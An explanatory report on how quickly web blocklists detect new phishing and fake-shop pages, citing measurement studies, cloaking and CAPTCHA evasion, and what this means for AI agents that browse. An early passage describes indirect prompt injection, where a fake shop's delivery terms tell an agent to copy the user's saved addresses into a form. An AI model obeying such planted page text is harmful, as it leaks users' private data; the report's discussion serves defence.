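# How quickly new malicious web pages are detected, and what that means for protecting AI agents

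## How web blocklists work and how their speed is measured

A web blocklist is a list of addresses judged malicious. A browser or other program checks an address against the list before it opens the page. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Opera use Google's list, Safe Browsing, while Edge uses a separate Microsoft service, SmartScreen. Both cover phishing (impersonating a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, payment details or other secrets), malware and some other scams. Every new page is unlisted at first. Its time to detection is the time from a stated starting point until a list includes it, and published measurements of that time differ enormously.

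Suppose that a user asks an AI agent to find a cheap pair of walking boots and order them. The agent searches and finds a shop page. Its software checks the address against a blocklist and finds no match, so the agent opens the page and begins to fill in the order form. The shop is fake. The page went live an hour ago, on a domain that its owner registered three weeks earlier. The blocklist check could not reveal this, because a page can be missing from a blocklist either because it is harmless or because nobody has detected it yet.

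Here, an AI agent is a language model that opens pages, clicks, fills in forms or uses other tools on a user's behalf. An AI browser is a web browser with such an agent built in, and its usual address check may run before any content reaches the agent. Other agents fetch pages from a company's servers, and these have an address check only if the developer has added one. According to Google's *Overview* of Safe Browsing, developers can query the service from their own programs, free of charge for non-commercial use.

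A fake shop can take money through an agent just as it can from a person. Unlike people, agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in a page or document so that a model reading it treats it as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the page's words together as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, the fake shop's delivery terms might include an instruction to copy the user's other saved addresses into the order form. A human customer would find that odd and ignore it, but an agent might comply.

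An attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, so a filter that reads the text has to handle phrasings it wasn't built on. An agent's operator might therefore use URL reputation, which judges a web address by its history, age, owner or past behaviour rather than by what the page says now. Services that do this already exist, the check can run before the model reads the page, and the page's wording can't affect the result. But a page that is one hour old has very little history, so the check's usefulness depends on how soon someone records that the page is malicious.

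### From a new page to a listed one

A malicious page goes through four steps between its launch and a browser warning, and each step can add delay. A person or an automated system discovers the page, a classifier or a human reviewer judges it, the operator adds it to the blocklist, and the updated list reaches the browser.

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (2010), by the Google engineers Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, describes the first three in detail for the system that Google switched on in November 2008. Each day the system took in about a thousand user reports and five million addresses from spam collected by Gmail. To protect privacy, it generally took up an address from spam only after several different Gmail users had received it. That route would therefore have missed a page sent to one target, or a shop that finds its customers through search results.

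Pages can also reach a blocklist through telemetry, the data that browsers send back from users' machines. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) traced this process through Chrome's source code in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*. Chrome downloads two small models, one that looks at a page's code and text and one that looks at its appearance. When a user opens a page, the browser scores it with both. If either score passes a threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the address to Google, whose servers assess the page separately and may add it to the list for all users. In principle, this can catch a malicious page the first time someone visits it. In the team's May 2020 experiment, however, telemetry contributed little to the shared list, and test sites were added mainly when the researchers reported them directly. The browser's models also consistently failed to block phishing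 pages that had no login form, which suggests they would be poor at catching fake shops.

Microsoft says SmartScreen uses a similar mix of inputs: user feedback, outside data providers and its own models. It also says Edge users can report an unsafe page from the browser's help menu.

Google's 2008 system for classifying pages first dropped addresses that belonged to any of 2,778 well-known sites. For the rest, it extracted features from the address, such as a brand name in an odd place. It then looked up where the site was hosted and loaded the page in an automated browser to record its contents. A statistical model (logistic regression) combined these features to estimate the probability that the page was phishing. If the probability was high enough, the system added the page to the blocklist without human review. People reviewed less than one percent of the input.

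Cloaking interferes with the loading step. A cloaked site shows a harmless page to some visitors, such as security scanners, and the malicious page to others, so the classifier may score the harmless page instead of the one victims see.

Whittaker and colleagues put precision first when setting the threshold for blocking a page, because nearly all the pages that such a system examines are harmless. In the first half of 2009 the classifier listed 165,382 phishing pages, or roughly 900 a day. With millions of pages coming in each day, a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning one in every thousand harmless pages is wrongly blocked, would produce several times as many errors as correct detections. Google kept the rate "well below" 0.1%. The engineers considered the 3% rate of an earlier academic design too high to use without further review. The strict threshold needed to keep errors this low leaves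 doubtful pages unlisted until more evidence arrives.

The classifier also learned from pages already on the list. This works when new phishing pages resemble old ones, as Whittaker and colleagues found many do, but there is less reason to expect it to work on a new kind of page. Their working definition of phishing covers only pages that falsely claim to act for a third party in order to confuse viewers. A page that impersonates nobody but hides an instruction for a language model in its text does not obviously meet that definition.

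Human review, the older alternative, is slow. PhishTank, a public list whose members check each other's submissions, had a median review time of over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty hours in June. Phishing pages of the period stayed active for about three days on average, but most lasted less than a day, so many of PhishTank's verdicts must have come after the page was gone.

### How Chrome checks an address

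Once Google has listed a page, the verdict still has to reach the user. For many years Chrome relied on a copy of the list stored on the device. That copy contains no readable addresses. Google runs each malicious address through SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a fixed string of 32 bytes called a hash. The same address always gives the same hash. To save memory, the device generally keeps only the first four bytes of each one, the prefix. Google (2022) explained the check that follows when a user opens a page:

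1. Chrome puts the address into a standard form and derives shorter versions of it. For a page called "sale" on the subdomain "shop", it takes the subdomain with and without the page name, and the main domain with and without the page name.
2. It hashes all four versions and compares them with the prefixes on the device.
3. If nothing matches, Chrome treats the address as safe and loads the page. This happens for more than 99% of the addresses checked.
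4. If a prefix matches, Chrome sends that prefix to Google and receives the full hashes of all listed addresses that begin with it.
5. Chrome warns the user only if one of those full hashes equals one that it computed in step 2.

The last two steps are necessary because unrelated addresses can share their first four bytes. Checking the shorter versions catches a malicious page that has moved to a new subdomain of a domain Google has listed, but a newly registered domain matches nothing at any level.

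At step 3, a page that Google had just listed could still get through, because Chrome refreshed its stored list only every 30 to 60 minutes. Google's *Migration From V4*, a guide for developers moving off the fourth version of the protocol, puts the usual lag at 20 to 50 minutes and attributes about 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale lists. The rest must have other causes, such as devices that cannot hold the whole list and pages that were not on Google's own list.

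In March 2024 Google announced that Chrome's default mode, Standard protection, would check addresses in real time against the list on Google's servers. It said it was making the change because most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes. The company expected to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome’s Standard Safe Browsing Now Has Real-Time URL Protection*.

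The fifth version of the protocol, current in 2026, replaces an approach Google calls "allow-by-default" with one it calls "check-by-default". A program that uses it downloads a list of likely-benign sites, the Global Cache, alongside the list of threats. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, if the address matches the Global Cache, the program skips the server and checks the threat list stored on the device. Otherwise, the program looks through its saved answers from recent checks and sends Google the four-byte prefixes those answers don't cover. The server returns the full hashes of listed threats that share those prefixes, and the program compares them as before. Chrome encrypts the prefixes and sends them through a relay operated by another company, Fastly, so that Google doesn't see the user's network address and Fastly doesn't see the prefixes.

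If the server does not answer this check, the program falls back on the stored list, which has older data. If the stored list shows a match and the request to confirm it also fails, the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode* returns "safe". Google also said in its March 2024 announcement that it was introducing a way for pages to load while the check is still in progress. This is a small risk for a person, because the warning will probably appear before they have typed a password, but an agent could have read the entire page by then.

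Other browsers did not all get the change at the same time. In 2023, Mozilla said that Firefox still used version 4 of Safe Browsing, while Brave planned to adopt version 5, according to gHacks' *Google enables real time checks in Chrome's Safe Browsing security feature*.

Real-time checking removes most of the delay between listing a malicious site and blocking it for users, but it doesn't help find new malicious sites sooner. Google said that in Standard protection, the real-time check covers only sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed to be unsafe. For sites that are too new or that cloak themselves, Google recommends Enhanced Protection, an opt-in mode in which Chrome sends Google more data and machine-learning models are used to assess pages that aren't on any list. By Google's most recent count, in 2025, more than a billion people had turned it on.

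Google extended that mode in October 2026. A language model, Gemini, now analyses the text of some pages on Google's servers to identify which brand a page represents and what it seems intended to do. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that Safe Browsing combines this analysis with domain reputation and other signals to reach a verdict, and that Chrome sends the text only when a site already shows strong signs of a scam. Chrome also gained a second, milder warning for "suspicious" sites, which resemble known malicious ones but have not been confirmed as malicious. This loosens the constraint that kept doubtful pages off the list in 2009, because a wrong warning does less harm when it is not a full red screen. It is hard to say how much, because Google gave no thresholds and no estimate of how many more warnings to expect, as Rijo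 (2026) pointed out in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*. Google states that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer, but it based that figure on the average number of warnings that users of the two modes see, which does not measure the share of malicious pages blocked.

Microsoft Edge sends information about the address to the SmartScreen service without using Google's hashed prefixes, which gives Microsoft more detail and the user less privacy. SmartScreen sorts sites into top traffic, dangerous and unknown. Edge blocks dangerous sites immediately. For unknown sites, which would normally include an hour-old shop, SmartScreen checks the reputation before deciding whether to allow access. According to *Understanding SmartScreen and Network Protection* (2025), a post on text/plain, a Microsoft employee's personal blog, Edge checks pages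 and the frames inside them but not the scripts and images that a page loads. Chrome checked those as well, according to Google's 2022 account.

### Why published delays run from minutes to months

The fake boot shop can have several correct times to detection. Suppose its owner registered the domain on 1 March and put the page up at 9:00 on 22 March. The first customer paid at 9:40, somebody reported the page to a blocklist operator at 11:00, and the operator listed it at 11:20.

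| The clock starts when | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| the owner registers the domain | 21 days |
| the page goes live | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| the first victim pays | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| the operator receives the first report | 20 minutes |

A blocklist company might quote the last row, and a researcher who works with registration records might quote the first. The agent arrived at 10:00 and was unprotected whichever row is used. The measurement can also end at different times. A device that refreshes its stored list hourly, and last did so at 11:10, shows the warning only at 12:10.

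Studies differ in how they choose pages as much as in how they measure time. Many take their pages from a feed, a running list of suspected phishing addresses that a company or community publishes. A feed contains only pages that somebody has already found. If its contributors also report to Google, Safe Browsing may have listed a page before the study tests it, which makes initial coverage (the share of pages already blocked at the first test) look high. If the feed publishes pages only after human review, as PhishTank does, the study misses each page's first hours, when it was most likely to be both active and unlisted.

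Researchers can get an exact starting time by building harmless imitations of phishing pages and timing how long blocklists take to respond. *PhishTime* tested Safe Browsing, SmartScreen and Opera's blocklist in controlled experiments over a year, and Pourmohamad and colleagues observed 14 groups of 35 test sites over seven days. But a test page has no spam campaign promoting it and no victims to report it, so it lacks some of the usual ways of being discovered, and the measured delay may be longer than for a real page.

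A median delay computed only over listed pages can understate how long detection takes, because it leaves out the pages that a blocklist never adds. Suppose a blocklist adds six of ten malicious pages 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours, 6 hours and 24 hours after they go live, and never adds the other four. The median over the six listed pages is 90 minutes, the midpoint between 1 hour and 2 hours. If the four misses are counted as longer than any observed delay, the median over all ten pages rises tenfold to 15 hours, the midpoint between 6 hours and 24 hours.

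If the blocklist also missed the two pages it previously caught after 6 and 24 hours, only four listed pages would remain, and their median time to listing would be 45 minutes. Its reported speed would double even though it caught fewer pages. There would no longer be a median for all ten pages, because more than half would never be listed.

Measuring coverage at a fixed time avoids the problem. In both versions of the example, the blocklist covers three pages out of ten after one hour, and nobody has to decide how to treat the missed pages.

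In the April 2023 experiment by Pourmohamad and colleagues, 10% of the test pages without cloaking were on the blocklist within the first hour and 51% after seven days. The median time to listing for these pages depends heavily on whether unlisted pages count. If only listed pages count, the median is the time by which about a quarter of the sample was on the list. If all pages count, it is close to the time of the week's last listing, because the blocklist only just covered half the sample. Most cloaked pages remained unblocked, so no median exists when all of them count, and a median over listed pages would describe only the few that were blocked.

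## Victims' visits to real phishing pages, timed against detection

The harm done by listing a phishing page late depends on how many victims visit before it is listed. Normally, only the criminal running the page has a full record of when victims visited. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recovered part of that record for one heavily impersonated company. About 63% of the victims whose visits they could time had visited before the page first appeared in a phishing feed.

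### How the company's logs showed the victims

A phishing page that imitates a company's login page often doesn't hold copies of everything it displays. Its code may fetch the logo, a font or a script from the real company's server, and this leaves a trail:

1. A victim opens the fake page, and the victim's browser asks the real company's server for the logo.
2. The request usually includes the address of the page that needs the logo, so the phishing address goes into the company's log with a time beside it.
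3. If the victim has used the real site in the same browser before, the request may also carry an identifier that links it to an account.
4. The company can check later whether a criminal took money from that account.

Some phishing pages also redirect victims to the real site after taking their details, and the log then shows where the victims came from. These visits made up 28% of the records.

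The researchers, from Arizona State University, PayPal, Google and Samsung, named their method Golden Hour after the period when attackers profit most because defences have yet to catch up. They applied it to logs covering October 2018 to September 2019 from a company they describe only as a major financial services provider. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) identify the company as PayPal in *7 Days Later*.

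Because most requests for a company's logo have nothing to do with phishing, the team kept only those that matched addresses in one of two phishing feeds, the company's own and that of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry consortium. After removing false matches, they had 19.4 million records covering 404,628 phishing addresses. About 4.8 million came from people the company could link to an account, and 3.8 million came from crawlers, the automated programs that security firms and others use to inspect pages. The remaining 10.8 million came from attackers and people the company couldn't identify.

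The 4.8 million "victims" in the study's abstract are visits, and one person could make several. The number of people was probably nearer two million, which is the result of dividing the visits by 2.43, the average number of page loads per victim. Figures from Oest and colleagues' slides give a similar result. They estimated 148,000 suspected successful attacks on these users, based on the 7.42% of identifiable visitors who later suffered fraud, and dividing 148,000 by 7.42% also gives about two million.

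### The average attack, hour by hour

Oest and colleagues timed every visit relative to detection, which they defined as the first appearance of the phishing address in a feed. Their average timeline below also shows the time since the first recorded visit.

| Event | Relative to detection | Since first recorded visit |
|---|---|---|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page | 9 h 42 min before | 0 |
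| First victim | 8 h 44 min before | 58 min |
| Page appears in a phishing feed | 0 | 9 h 42 min |
| Browser warnings approach their full effect | about 7 h after | about 16 h 40 min |
| Last victim | 12 h 26 min after | 22 h 8 min |

The first row is the best estimate the logs provide of when a page went live, though the page may already have been online for a while. The team had good reason to think these early visitors were attackers, because Morocco and Indonesia together accounted for 17% of first visits by people with no known account, but neither country was among the top fifteen for first visits by known customers.

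The 63% figure covers only visitors whose accounts a criminal later entered or defrauded, so nearly everyone in it had probably fallen for the page. Victims kept arriving after detection, at a slower pace, for another twelve hours. (The study's figures for before and after, 62.73% and 37.73%, add up to slightly more than 100%. One of them is presumably a slip, too small to matter here.)

Browsers don't start warning users the moment an address appears in a feed. To estimate when warnings took effect, the researchers tracked the proportion of victims using browsers with built-in phishing protection and compared it with the level just before detection. They used a proportion so that a general fall in traffic wouldn't look like an effect of the warnings. It fell to 72% of its earlier level an hour after detection and 44% after two hours, and stayed below 10% from about the seventh hour. The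 share of victims who arrived before their browser would have warned them must therefore be higher than 63%.

Oest and colleagues studied phishing emails that customers had forwarded to the company and found that the first report from a recipient came an average of 9.62 hours after the first email in a campaign. That is slightly longer than the average time from first victim to detection, so a blocklist that relied on such reports would have learned of most pages after most victims had visited. The team recommended treating user reports as a secondary source. A day after detection, visits were again growing faster than the number of emails sent, which suggests that people were still opening old emails.

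The abstract gives 21 hours as the length of the average campaign, from its start to its last victim. Detection came less than nine hours after the first victim, and the 21 hours also include the twelve hours of visits that followed detection. The full title of Infosec Institute's *Phishing attack timeline* wrongly presents the figure as a detection time, with "21 hours from target to detection". The article also describes the 21 hours as ending when the site was closed down, but a page can stay online after its last victim has left.

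In *7 Days Later*, Lee and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They acknowledge that people may visit a phishing page before APWG lists it, but they call this window "minimal", citing Oest and colleagues. The window lasts nearly nine hours and contains most of the known victims, so it is hard to call it minimal.

The average fraudulent transaction on a victim's account came 5.19 days after the visit, although the fastest took less than an hour. Oest and colleagues regard the 7.42% fraud rate as a lower bound, since they could not see fraud at other companies or what happened to visitors without a known account. But they report no comparison group of customers who never visited a phishing page, so some of the fraud may have had another cause. Victims who loaded more pages than average and then returned to the real site were ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal, which suggests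 that phishing explains much of the fraud.

The company had a chance to intervene because days passed between a victim's visit and the theft. During the study, the researchers told the company about tens of thousands of visits so it could secure the accounts, and it then adopted the system permanently. Securing an account can help after a criminal has obtained the password, if the company learns which account to protect, but it wouldn't recover a payment to a fake shop.

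### Most victims went to a few campaigns

These averages weight every attack equally, but the attacks varied greatly in size. The largest 5% accounted for 78% of visits by known customers, and the largest 10% for 89%. A blocklist could therefore catch 90% of attacks and still miss most of the victims, if the attacks it missed were the largest.

Oest and colleagues studied the large attacks by grouping phishing addresses that shared a domain into campaigns. The average campaign lasted 13.55 days from the first compromised visitor to the last. This is compatible with the 21-hour figure because a domain can host a succession of short-lived addresses. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on a legitimate site's domain that attackers had taken over, and its 41 reported addresses drew 145,306 visits from known customers. Another campaign drew 49,627 visits in a single day.

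The team reported pages from the largest campaigns by hand. By the time many of those addresses were on the blocklists, the attackers had moved to other addresses on the same server. Blocklisting the whole domain would have dealt with this in some cases, but eight of the twenty largest campaigns used domains belonging to legitimate sites, and blocking those would also have turned away the sites' regular visitors.

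Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019), in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, found a different distribution of campaign lengths in suspicious emails reported to an organisation. Most campaigns either disappeared by the next day or persisted for long periods, and few lasted between 2 and 100 days. Sixteen of the twenty largest campaigns in *Sunrise to Sunset* fell within that range. Van der Heijden and Allodi measured emails received, while *Sunrise to Sunset* measured victims' visits, so both results can be correct. The very short campaigns that dominate a count of emails may not be the ones that catch the most people.

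Counting pages can also mislead about changes over time. *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by Doupé, a co-author of the study, describes a second use of Golden Hour, on traffic from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Visits by victims reached record numbers even though reports of phishing hostnames to two major clearinghouses had not increased.

### How far the timeline still applies

The study covers only phishing pages that imitated one company and either loaded something from its servers or sent people back to its site. Such pages were on 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames that impersonated the company. The company accounted for 10.6% of hostnames in APWG's feed with an identified target, so the study could cover roughly 4% of known phishing.

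Lee and colleagues object to generalising from this sample because other research found that most phishing sites did not depend on files from the brand they imitated. The objection is fair, though the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A company can search its own logs for pages that load its logo, so such pages may reach a feed sooner than others. If they do, the typical delay for phishing pages in general would be longer than nine hours. The sample also excludes the fake boot shop from the earlier example, since it impersonates nobody.

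The choice of pages introduces a clearer bias. Oest and colleagues could include a page only if it eventually appeared in a feed. Every victim of a page that nobody ever found would count as arriving before detection, so leaving those pages out makes the 63% too low. A median delay calculated only over listed pages has a similar omission.

The data are also from 2018 and 2019, before Chrome checked addresses against Google's servers in real time. That change probably affects only a small part of the timeline, because Chrome's stored list was usually less than an hour old. Stale copies therefore can't explain most of the seven hours warnings took to approach full effect. Getting pages from the feeds onto the browsers' own lists presumably took much of that time, and real-time checks don't speed up that step.

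Lee and colleagues later updated part of the timeline. They followed 286,237 addresses for five months, starting when APWG published each one and revisiting it every 30 minutes until it went offline. Half were offline within 5.46 hours, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. The median for pages imitating the US Postal Service was 1.76 hours.

Google Safe Browsing listed only 18.4% of the addresses in the paper's data. For those, the median delay was 5.8 hours and the average was 108.73 hours. The abstract also states that 84% of sites were down before Google detected them, but the body of the paper links this figure to the 108.73-hour average, which some very slow listings pulled far above the median. The 84% is therefore not the share of individual listings that came too late.

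Lee and colleagues counted each address once to get 18.4%, whereas Oest and colleagues counted victims when they found that browser warnings eventually stopped more than 90% of successful attacks. Both results can be true if Google tends to list the pages that attract many visitors, because it would then protect most people while missing most addresses. The newer data offer some support for this, since the listed pages had a median life of 7.86 hours and the unlisted ones 2.67 hours. The studies also differ in the years they cover and the companies imitated. Lee and colleagues compared addresses with the list that Google distributes under version 4 of its protocol, so their result leaves out any extra protection from Chrome's real-time checks or its opt-in Enhanced Protection.

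This work doesn't record when victims visited, and neither does *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), which measures how long after registration a domain is listed. So they can't show whether the share of victims who arrive before detection has changed since 2019.

*Tracking What Works* (2026), the closest recent counterpart, follows infections by infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other private data from a victim's computer. In one campaign, which the study presents as representative, the researchers' system recorded 13 infections before it identified the campaign and 170 afterward. Only 7% of the recorded victims came before detection, compared with 63% for the phishing pages. Detection here meant recognition by a research system, which didn't stop the infections. Speed may explain part of the difference. The infostealer campaigns that used software as bait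 took ten days to reach 64% of their observed infections, while the phishing attacks reached a similar share of their victims about nine hours after the first victim.

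## Test phishing sites that time the blocklists, and the effect of cloaking

Logs of real attacks show when victims arrived, but rarely show exactly when a page went live or when a blocklist operator first learned of it. Researchers know both times when they launch and report harmless imitation phishing sites themselves.

An older approach is to test protection tools on criminals' own pages as early as possible. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009) tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing pages less than 30 minutes old. Most of the tools caught under 20% of the pages at first. Twelve hours later, blocklists contained 47% to 83% of the pages, depending on the list. But 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours, so many pages probably reached a list after their campaign had ended.

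Two of the tools also used heuristics, general rules for recognising a suspicious page, and caught significantly more pages at the start. Those detections then took a long time to reach the blocklists.

None of the tools blocked any of 15,345 legitimate addresses. That is a good result for a toolbar, but the sample is too small to show whether false positives were rare enough for a system on Google's scale. A tool that wrongly blocked one page in 10,000 would have about a one in five chance of making no errors on this sample. At that rate, it would have made 500 errors a day on the five million addresses that Google took from spam daily.

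### How the experiments work

Even a page less than 30 minutes old is one that somebody has already found. Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019), in *PhishFarm*, removed this dependence by making 2,380 phishing sites of their own. Each test went as follows:

1. The team registered a new .com domain for each site. In the main test the addresses consisted of random English words, so they contained no brand name that could give the site away.
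2. The site showed a copy of PayPal's login page, with PayPal's permission. The form didn't transmit any passwords.
3. The team reported the site once, to a single organisation, through the form or email address that organisation offers to the public.
4. For the next 72 hours, computers opened the address in six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes and checked a screenshot for the red of a warning page. The site sent these computers a blank page, so that the monitoring wouldn't itself set off a detection.

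A pilot in mid-2017 divided 400 test phishing sites among ten organisations, and the main test in July 2018 divided 1,980 among five. One site in six was open to every visitor. The rest used cloaking, which filtered visitors by device, location, signs that they belonged to a security company, or whether their browser ran scripts.

*PhishTime* used an improved version of the same system for 2,862 sites, launched in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. The main change was that the team reported most sites to Google, APWG, PhishTank, PayPal and others at the same time. It then watched those sites for seven days.

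| Organisation that received the report | Uncloaked sites blocked | Cloaked sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 36% |
| APWG | 58% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 17% |
| PayPal | 17% | 14% |
| PhishTank | 11% | 3% |

These are the shares of sites that at least one desktop browser blocked within 72 hours in the 2018 test. The last column averages the five kinds of cloaking. Browsers blocked 97% of the uncloaked phishing pages reported to Google and 11% of the identical pages reported to PhishTank. The organisations also shared little with each other, and Edge, Internet Explorer and Opera blocked none of the sites reported to Google.

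*PhishFarm* found that browsers blocked 49.4% of uncloaked sites and 23.0% of cloaked ones, after a mean of 126 and 238 minutes respectively. These percentages exclude sites that no crawler tried to visit. Across all sites, they fall to 41% and 19%. The uncloaked figure reflects who received the reports more than how well a blocklist can recognise a phishing page. But cloaking clearly made a difference, because both groups of sites were reported to the same five organisations.

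### How quickly a blocklist acts on a report

The blocklists did much better when reports went everywhere at once. The table shows results from *PhishTime* for three kinds of site, giving coverage after seven days and then the median delay from report to listing, averaged over the rounds.

| Kind of site | Chrome, desktop | Edge, desktop | Chrome, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 92.9%, 57 min | 93.2%, 2 h 48 min | 57.8%, 17 h 30 min |
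| Visible only on mobile devices | 100%, 55 min | 100%, 2 h 39 min | 0% |
| Cloaked and reached through a redirect | 84.3%, 2 h 43 min | 86.6%, 10 h 1 min | 9.3%, 11 h 19 min |

(The study's text gives Edge's delay for uncloaked sites as 3 hours 47 minutes, but the six medians behind it average an hour less.)

Google's coverage of uncloaked sites was between 98% and 100% in five of the six rounds. In the other, in September 2019, it fell to 64.8%, and SmartScreen's fell to 61.1%. The team ruled out a fault of its own, then noticed that reports to PayPal no longer brought crawlers to most of the sites. PayPal acknowledged the problem and fixed it. The team couldn't exclude other causes, but if this was the main one, a failure at one company reduced the coverage of two competing blocklists by over a third, even though Google was receiving the reports directly.

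The 57 minutes is close to a best case, because the researchers reported each site as soon as it went live, using a Google reporting channel that wasn't yet public. In the real attacks studied in *Sunrise to Sunset*, the first report from a recipient came, on average, more than nine hours into an email campaign. If a blocklist takes only about an hour to add an undisguised page once it's reported, much of the delay in real attacks must come from the time it takes someone to find the page.

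In a later experiment, run in April 2023 by Pourmohamad and colleagues, Google's blocklist included only 51% of uncloaked pages after seven days. This is a reason not to treat 93% as the normal level, but it doesn't show that Google's list got worse, because the two experiments used different sites and reporting methods.

A malicious page can sometimes be identified from its address alone. In the 2017 pilot, some of the addresses contained PayPal's name or misleading words, and Microsoft's browsers warned about many of these immediately, before any crawler had opened the page. In the 2018 test, the addresses contained random words, and no browser blocked a site that a crawler hadn't visited. The fake boot shop imitates no brand, so its address wouldn't trigger an early warning either.

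Blocklists were still much faster than takedown, the removal of a site by its hosting company or domain registrar. While *PhishTime* was running, the team and PayPal found that one major takedown company took a median of 23.6 hours to get criminals' phishing sites removed.

### Why cloaked sites stay off the lists

Cloaking works partly by keeping crawlers out. In the 2018 test, at least one crawler retrieved the phishing page on 97% of the uncloaked sites that crawlers tried to visit, but on only 61% of the cloaked ones. Even when a crawler did retrieve the phishing page, browsers blocked cloaked sites less often: a little over a third of them, compared with about half of the uncloaked ones. Oest and colleagues suspected that information was getting lost between organisations, so one organisation's crawler might see the phishing page without the blocklist operator learning of it.

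Cloaking can also make a site more likely to be blocked. SmartScreen blocked 36% and 45% of the sites in two of the five cloaked groups, compared with 21% of the uncloaked ones. The researchers thought Microsoft might be treating cloaking as evidence of phishing, which would be sensible because few legitimate sites hide their login pages from security companies.

*PhishTime* tested whether adding evidence to a report makes Google more likely to blocklist a phishing site. In December 2019 the team put up 108 sites that showed the phishing page only to visitors from one country. It reported half of them to Google as bare addresses and half through a Chrome extension that also sends a screenshot, the page's code and other evidence. Google listed 20.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second. The median delays, 38 minutes for the first group and 10 hours 13 minutes for the second, are misleading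 because they include only the sites that were listed. The bare reports led to a few quick listings and then almost none. The two groups had equal coverage by the fifth hour, and after that coverage kept growing only for the sites reported with evidence.

Crawlers retrieved half of the sites in the bare-address group, more than twice as many as Google listed. So the extra evidence may help the system classify a page even when a crawler can reach it.

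### Missing warnings on phones

The *PhishFarm* tests also found a fault unrelated to cloaking. Chrome and Safari on phones showed no warnings for any of the test sites in 2017 or 2018, although their settings implied that protection was on. Firefox's mobile version worked in 2017 but failed in 2018. Google had moved phones to a new version of its service, designed to use less data, that didn't work as intended. According to *PhishFarm*, Google's list was supposed to protect nearly 76% of the mobile market at the time.

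The researchers had reported their first results to Google, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and APWG in February 2018, and contacted them again when the main test showed that phones still showed no warnings. Mozilla fixed Firefox in mid-September 2018, and Google fixed its service a few days later. Google also began to list sites visible only on mobile devices, which nobody had listed during the main test. APWG's handling of two kinds of cloaking had improved between the pilot and the main test, and PayPal had started to get past script-based cloaking.

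A year later, the repair no longer fully worked. As the table above shows, Chrome blocked every mobile-only phishing site on desktop, where the pages wouldn't open, but none on mobile. Mobile Firefox did show warnings for these sites, because it had switched to the full desktop list. When the *PhishTime* team reported this, Google acknowledged the gap and said it was working on it. Opera added new sources of phishing addresses and found that this also removed the differences between its desktop and mobile warnings.

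The warnings were missing for over a year, including about seven months after the researchers first told the companies about their results. This is still relevant because software with a built-in AI agent may rely on a service to check addresses in the same way. If the check fails and returns "safe" without an error, the result looks the same as when a working check finds nothing wrong.

### Pages behind a human-verification check

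Blocklists did worst on sites that show the phishing page only after the visitor acts like a person, for example by passing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from programs. In November 2019, *PhishTime* tested 324 such sites in six groups. Google and Opera listed none of them within seven days. Microsoft's SmartScreen listed 43% of one group, apparently because it mistook the check's code for malware, and none of the others. Google and Microsoft both listed every site in a comparison group with ordinary cloaking, so the reports were clearly getting through.

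These pages were uncommon at the time. Earlier in 2019, the team had followed 4,393 real PayPal phishing addresses and reported those that no blocklist had caught. Two hours later, 183 were still unlisted. Of these, 96 went offline without ever being listed, and only eight of the 96 required some human action.

In *CrawlPhish* (2021), Zhang, Oest and colleagues studied cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser. The share of phishing sites using it rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. The team also put up 150 test sites that required user interaction and reported them. Chrome and Opera then blocked none of the sites, and Edge blocked 21. These results come from slides by Doupé, a member of the team.

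More recent work suggests that more criminals now use CAPTCHAs. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that phishing pages behind a CAPTCHA could defeat all the leading commercial and academic detectors, at almost no cost to the attacker. The security company Trend Micro reported in September 2025 that it had seen more phishing behind fake CAPTCHA pages since January. A scanner that opens such a page reaches only the CAPTCHA. *CloudFlare Anti-Security For Phishing*, by DomainTools, describes a campaign that used a genuine verification service. It sent visitors who failed its checks to a legitimate site such as Google, so an analyst who followed the link might see nothing wrong.

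However, *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) found that the same verification service was still relatively rare across the groups of similar phishing pages it studied, although nearly all the groups did some basic fingerprinting of the visitor's browser. Trend Micro reported a trend in its own observations, while this study measured prevalence, so CAPTCHA pages may well have been spreading from a low base. Neither timed the browsers' blocklists. The zeros from 2019 remain the clearest measurement for this kind of page, but Google may have improved on them since.

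### How common cloaking is now

Most phishing sites come from kits, which are sets of ready-made files that a criminal installs on a server. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 78% had some form of evasion. About 46% blocked visitors from particular network addresses, and 24% blocked particular internet providers. One kit in ten used almost the same list of unwanted visitors, and the methods hardly developed over the period, so the researchers think many kits should be easier to detect.

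*PhishParrot* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found a higher rate, with cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits. The samples and definitions differ, and neither percentage is the share of phishing sites that use cloaking, because a popular kit can produce thousands of sites and an obscure one only a few.

*PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) counted addresses instead of kits, using 6,020 phishing addresses from 103 campaigns that analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national team for computer security incidents, had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners had failed to get the phishing content from 77% of the addresses. The failure rate rose from 49% in 2023 to 95% in 2024 and 100% in early 2025.

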